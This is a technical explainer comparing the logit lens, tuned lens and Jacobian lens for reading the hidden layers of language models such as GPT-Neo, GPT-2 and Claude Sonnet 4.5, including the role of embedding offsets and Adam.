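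A divergence of 17 bits is suspiciously high. A lens that ignored the hidden state and gave all 50,257 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most log₂ 50,257, or 15.6 bits. The correction for GPT-Neo's input layer did worse than that, so it probably needed more training steps. The comparison may show that GPT-Neo's early layers are hard to fit a correction to, rather than that they contain less information.

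Tied embeddings can't be the main difference between GPT-Neo and GPT-2, since GPT-2 has them too. The gap with Pythia is also mostly gone by around layer 10, which is too early to explain why GPT-Neo-2.7B stayed unreadable with the last-block lens until layer 21.

Tying could still matter if the two models handle it differently. A shared matrix has to work for both embedding and unembedding, and a model can compensate for a poor fit near its input or its output. The commenter who found the offset thought that GPT-2's first MLP is effectively part of its embedding, and that GPT-Neo's last block might effectively be part of its unembedding. This would explain why GPT-2's middle layers are readable and GPT-Neo's aren't, even though both models use tying.

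GPT-Neo's shared matrix looks more like an output matrix than an input matrix, which is not what one might expect if the model made its adjustment at the output end. After the best linear alignment, its average cosine similarity is 0.637 with Pythia's output matrix and 0.507 with Pythia's input matrix. The study attributes this to training. In a tied OLMo-1B trained from scratch for the study, about 70% of the gradient reaching the shared matrix in the first 1,000 steps came from the output side. Multiplying the input side's gradient by five reduced the matrix's similarity to an untied output matrix, as expected, but only from 0.384 to 0.369. This effect seems too small to support an explanation of GPT-Neo.

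The optimiser is another candidate, at least for the offset. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, start from the gradient that a tied embedding receives through the output layer. For token i, with predicted probability p_i and final hidden state h, it is

$$g_i = -(\delta_{it} - p_i)\,h$$

where δ_it is 1 for the correct token t and 0 for all others. Added up over the whole vocabulary, these gradients come to zero, because the probabilities sum to 1. Plain gradient descent therefore moves individual embeddings but leaves their mean where it was. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, divides each token's update by a running measure of how large that token's gradients have been. Rare tokens have small gradients, so Adam scales their updates up more, the updates no longer cancel, and the mean drifts away from zero.

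To test this, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained pairs of models with the GPT-2 architecture, one with standard Adam and the other with a version that applies the same scaling to every token's embedding. They then divided the length of the mean embedding by the average length of the embeddings. This ratio was between 0.63 and 0.82 with standard Adam, and between 0.01 and 0.03 with the modified version.

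By the same measure, GPT-Neo 125M is at 11/11.4, or 0.96, and GPT-2 small is at roughly 0.47, estimated from its average cosine similarity. Adam can evidently create a large offset, but something else must determine how large. The amount of training data may be one factor, since the fraction in the 125-million-parameter models rose from 0.67 to 0.82 as the data increased from 5 to 20 billion tokens. Yet models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters, with a more modern architecture and trained on up to 210 billion tokens, only reached 0.40 to 0.45.

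Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk didn't run a logit lens on any of these models. Doing so would be a good experiment, because the two models in each pair differ only in how their embeddings were optimised. If the plain lens worked much better on the models without an offset, that would be the first direct evidence that the offset makes later layers unreadable.

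## Do learned corrections recover what the layers contain?

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns a correction for each layer without changing the model. It can fix both errors from the two-token examples, the missing constant and the change of coordinates. The Jacobian lens, which a team at Anthropic introduced in 2026, also corrects each layer, but it is meant to find concepts the model is using, whether or not they are about to appear in the text.

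### A constant, then a matrix

The plain lens sets all the remaining updates to zero. The simplest improvement is to replace them with a learned vector b_ℓ, which is the same for every text:

$$\text{LayerNorm}[h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

This can correct a constant offset. To handle a change of coordinates as well, Belrose and colleagues add a learned matrix A_ℓ:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

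The tuned lens keeps the model's own unembedding matrix, W_U, and learns a smaller matrix, A_ℓ, for each layer. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, A_ℓ has about 6.6 million entries, while a new unembedding matrix would have 50,257 × 2,560, or about 129 million, per layer. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also reports that new unembedding matrices took longer to train and often predicted worse.

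Training starts from the plain lens, with A_ℓ as the identity matrix (which leaves every vector unchanged). It then adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ to minimise the average KL divergence between the model's final output p and the lens's output:

$$\min_{A_\ell,\, b_\ell}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[D_{KL}\big(p \,\|\, \text{softmax}(\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell))\big)\Big]$$

Training the lenses takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. A full set for one model takes less than an hour on a machine with eight GPUs.

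Training the lens on the actual next token would reward it for using information the model doesn't use. In nostalgebraist's example, GPT-2 predicted a comma after "model with 175", and the real next word was "billion". If the hidden state contains information that points to "billion", a lens trained on the real text will learn to use it, even if GPT-2 never does. A lens trained on GPT-2's output is rewarded for predicting the comma instead, but it can still learn to predict that output from information GPT-2 uses only in later layers.

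### Results on GPT-Neo and BLOOM

On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the tuned lens has much less bias than the last-block lens. But low bias alone doesn't prove that a lens is good. Perplexity, which measures how well the lens predicts real text, is a harder test. A perplexity of 20 means that the lens is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the untrained lens in all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tested.

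For GPT-Neo, both the logit lens and the tuned lens kept the model's last block, so the results show how much the learned correction improves on the logit lens with that block, but not how well it would do without it. On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity than the logit lens with or without the last block.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* doesn't report results for the constant b_ℓ alone, which would have been the most direct test of whether a missing constant is GPT-Neo's main problem. Its appendix does test several small models, but on removing toxic language. The experiment used each lens to find MLP weights associated with toxic words, then switched off the worst ones. On OPT-125M, switching off 20 reduced the share of toxic outputs from 50% to 43% when the plain lens was used to choose them, and to 39% with the tuned lens.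 The same kind of edit made no significant difference on four other models, including GPT-Neo 125M.

A correction fitted to one layer usually works on neighbouring layers with only a modest loss. The loss is larger when the correction is fitted to a layer with rogue dimensions and applied to one without them than in the reverse case. Corrections fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model made by further training LLaMA. These results imply that neighbouring layers use related formats and that further training did not scramble them.

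The tuned lens also allowed Halawi and colleagues' experiment, which prompts a model with wrongly answered examples, to be repeated on BLOOM 560M and the 1.3B and 2.7B GPT-Neo models. On SICK, a test of how two sentences relate, accuracy peaked at about 40 to 45% in an early layer and fell to chance by the last one. This is some of the best evidence that the lens does more than predict the model's final answer, because the final answers were no better than chance and the higher accuracy must have come from information in the early layers that the output no longer showed.

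### Does the model use what the lens uses?

A lens can rely on features of the hidden state that don't matter to the model. To check for this, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions with the most influence on the tuned lens. They defined the influence of a direction v on a function f (either the lens or the rest of the model) as the change in output after erasing v:

$$\sigma(v; f) = \mathbb{E}_h\Big[D_{KL}\big(f(h) \,\|\, f(r(h,v))\big)\Big]$$

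Here r(h, v) replaces the part of h along v with its average over a dataset. The search finds the direction with the largest influence on the lens, then the most influential direction at right angles to it, and so on.

They then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but a small one on the model. But the search started from what matters to the lens, so it wasn't designed to find what the model uses and the lens leaves out.

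A second test, on Pythia 160M, replaced the values along the ten most influential directions with those from a different text and checked whether the lens's output and the model's output changed in the same way. The changes agreed more in later layers, and agreement was somewhat higher for the tuned lens than for the plain lens throughout.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, propose a different correction. They use a matrix called the Jacobian to describe how a small change in the hidden state at one layer would change the final hidden state. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which entry i of the final state changes as entry j of the earlier state changes.

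The rates depend on the text, so they average them over a thousand sequences of 128 tokens. They also average over positions, counting the effect of position t on itself and on every later position t′:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

$$\text{JacobianLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LayerNorm}[J_\ell h_\ell]\,W_U$$

The Jacobian lens is the same as the plain logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. It isn't trained to predict anything. It includes the effect on later words because a model may represent a concept for some time before using it.

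If a model's later blocks only swap two coordinates, the Jacobian is the matrix that swaps them, and the Jacobian lens decodes the earlier layers correctly. If the later blocks only subtract a constant offset, the Jacobian is the identity matrix, because subtracting a constant doesn't affect rates of change. The lens then makes the same mistakes as the plain logit lens, so it won't solve GPT-Neo's main problem if that problem is an offset that later blocks subtract.

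In experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measured effects on the second-to-last layer because including the last block sometimes made the readings noisier. This may be the wrong choice for GPT-Neo, where keeping the last block helped.

In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to review the work, gives an intuitive explanation for why average rates of change would work better than a trained correction. When a hidden state contains the concept "basketball", a trained correction learns what the final layer usually contains in such cases, including whatever the later layers have worked out from that concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of changes too small to set off that further processing, so it stays closer to what the hidden state contains now.

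There is a mathematical objection to this. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, show that the two approaches can coincide. Let f be the function from the earlier hidden state to the average of the current and later final states. If the hidden states follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \text{Cov}(f(h), h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

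The right-hand side is the matrix that predicts f(h) with the smallest average squared error, so the average Jacobian would itself be a kind of trained correction. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) reply in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that real hidden states are far from Gaussian, partly because a few entries are enormous. The average Jacobian can then be very different from the best-fitting matrix. For example, suppose h is a single number that is always 1 or −1, and f(h) = h³. The best-fitting line has slope 1, because f(h) always equals h, but the curve's slope at both points is 3.

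Ostrow and colleagues also work out which directions the averaging favours. For a direction v of length 1,

$$\|J_\ell v\| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v)$$

where a is the average size of the direction's effect, ρ_τ is how steady the effect is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c is how similar it is across texts. The last two are between 0 and 1. A direction with an effect of size 4 but a score of 0.5 on both kinds of consistency gets a weight of 1, and a perfectly consistent direction with an effect of size 2 gets a weight of 2. The lens should therefore be good at finding something like the topic of a document, which affects many later words in much the same way, and bad at finding information whose effect depends on context.

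Averaging only over similar hidden states is one way to lose less of this information. Ayonrinde and Lindsey's later version of the method does this. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), it sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each, and combines them.

### Three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues compared the plain, tuned and Jacobian lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate concept found in neither the prompt nor the answer. The prompts involve multi-step factual recall or arithmetic, association, translation, planning a rhyme, or recognising a misspelled word. In one example, the intermediate concept is Mars and the answer is "red".

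A concept counted as recovered if it was among a lens's top k tokens at any layer, and results for different values of k were combined into a single score. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the plain lens was modest for factual recall and association, and substantial for the other four. The tuned lens came last. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The plain lens also found "Mars" and "red" but produced only word fragments below layer 58.

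Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens recovered almost nothing on the association and rhyming prompts. This is because it had learned to predict the next token, which at the position they tested was a full stop or a line break.

They also tested whether the directions the lenses find affect the model's output. Each lens associates every token with a direction in the hidden state. On factual recall, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate concept changed the output about twice as much as removing either of the other lenses' directions. This is partly expected, because the Jacobian lens picks directions by their effect on the output.

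Swapping one concept for another is more convincing. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the method, describes a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. After the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the hidden state, Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. Just making the model more likely to say "ant" would not have produced that answer. Swaps succeeded substantially more often with the Jacobian lens than with the other two lenses, on models of three sizes.

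The ranking is almost reversed for agreement with the model's next-token prediction. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worst through most of the network, behind even the plain lens. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a good thing because they want the lens to show intermediate steps. Whether a correction "works" therefore depends on what one wants to read. The tuned lens is the better choice for finding when GPT-Neo's next-word prediction settles, but there is reason to distrust it when looking for intermediate steps that don't appear in the output.

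The comparison may be somewhat unfair to trained corrections, because the tuned lens only learns to predict the next token, while the Jacobian lens takes later tokens into account. Nanda points out in a review that versions of the Jacobian lens restricted to a single position score only slightly better than the plain lens. Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage may therefore come from using later tokens. Training a tuned lens to predict later tokens as well would help to test this.

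In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, none of the three lenses gave meaningful readings. The tuned lens still predicted the output better than the plain lens, but its matrix A_ℓ was practically the identity. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant b_ℓ, the tuned lens gave nearly the same output as the plain lens. They conclude that the tuned lens ignores the input in these layers.

This doesn't quite follow from the constant alone. If subtracting a constant revealed information about the text in Sonnet 4.5, as it did in the two-token example, the tuned lens's readings should have been meaningful, and they weren't. More likely, the constant just makes common tokens more probable.

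Gurnee and colleagues didn't run this comparison on GPT-Neo, but the same thing could be happening there. If so, some of the sensible-looking tokens that the tuned lens finds in GPT-Neo's early layers would be little more than common words. This would be easy to check by removing the constant or by seeing how much the readings change from text to text.

### Does the Jacobian lens work on smaller models?

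On GPT-2, the plain lens seems to be better, at least at predicting the next token. In a 2026 LessWrong post, a self-described beginner compared the lenses on 60 prompts by how highly each ranked the model's own top prediction. The plain lens did better at all 11 layers tested on GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 on GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer.

The tester fitted the Jacobian lens to only 30 sequences, and later to 150, instead of a thousand. The small sample probably doesn't explain why the lens lost, since more data barely changed the result, and on Sonnet 4.5 a Jacobian lens fitted to as few as ten sequences outperformed the others at finding intermediate concepts. A better defense of the lens is that Gurnee and colleagues also found it lost at next-token prediction, the only test on which they report it losing.

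But the tester also measured how well the lenses predicted tokens up to five positions further ahead, and the Jacobian lens did worse there too. On GPT-2 medium, the gap grew from about 5 nats at the nearest of these positions to about 7 at the furthest. One might expect a method that averages over later positions to do better at this. The result doesn't contradict the findings on Sonnet 4.5, because predicting a particular later word isn't the same as finding an unspoken concept, but those findings don't explain it either.

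*Anthropic's J-Lens*, a separate LessWrong post by a research engineer, also found that the Jacobian lens predicted GPT-2 medium's next token worse than the plain lens. It attributes this to a few directions that the Jacobian amplifies about ten times too much, which gives grammar and punctuation too much weight. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to the Jacobian (J_ℓ + λI) improved the predictions at every layer. Some improvement is inevitable, because the result approaches the plain lens as λ grows. At layer 12, though, the combination scored slightly higher than the plain lens (0.294 against 0.275), so the Jacobian seems to add something there.

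Results on newer open models are more favourable. The *J-Space* article tested Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer model from Google, with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The Jacobian lens showed "spiders" from layer 21, while the plain lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. *JLence*, a hobbyist's reproduction, suggests that the Jacobian lens's advantage depends on model size. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the plain lens matched or beat it in the middle layers. On the 7B version, the Jacobian lens agreed with the model's top prediction more often than the plain lens did, for example 10.7% of the time compared with 2.7% at layer 19. These are small tests, and the 7B result is hard to reconcile with the one on Sonnet 4.5, where the Jacobian lens was the worst predictor of the next token.

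Nanda and two colleagues tried to repeat Anthropic's tests on Qwen 3.6 27B, using 25 sequences to fit the lens. They report success on the translation and misspelling prompts. The rhyming and arithmetic tests failed, perhaps because of mistakes in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. The factual recall results were unclear. Swapping the final answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so the concept's direction may have worked only because it resembled the answer's.

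Yan and colleagues ran the six types of task on Qwen3-8B, without a plain or tuned lens for comparison. They found that most of the Jacobian's total strength comes from a small share of position pairs. When they used only the strongest 20% of pairs, the intermediate concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 places, up from 18.7, so a plain average over all positions evidently isn't the best way to fit the lens.

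There don't seem to be any published Jacobian lens results on GPT-Neo or Pythia. The closest parallel to the contrast between GPT-2 and GPT-Neo comes from *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which studies models that run the same layers several times. Given a prompt that required keeping a concept in mind without naming it, one model described a boot connecting with a sphere, avoiding the word "ball". In its middle layers, the Jacobian lens gave the unnamed sport a score of 0.54, while the plain lens gave only fragments of punctuation. In another model, Huginn-0125, the plain lens already showed the right word weakly at every depth, and the Jacobian lens made it stand out more.
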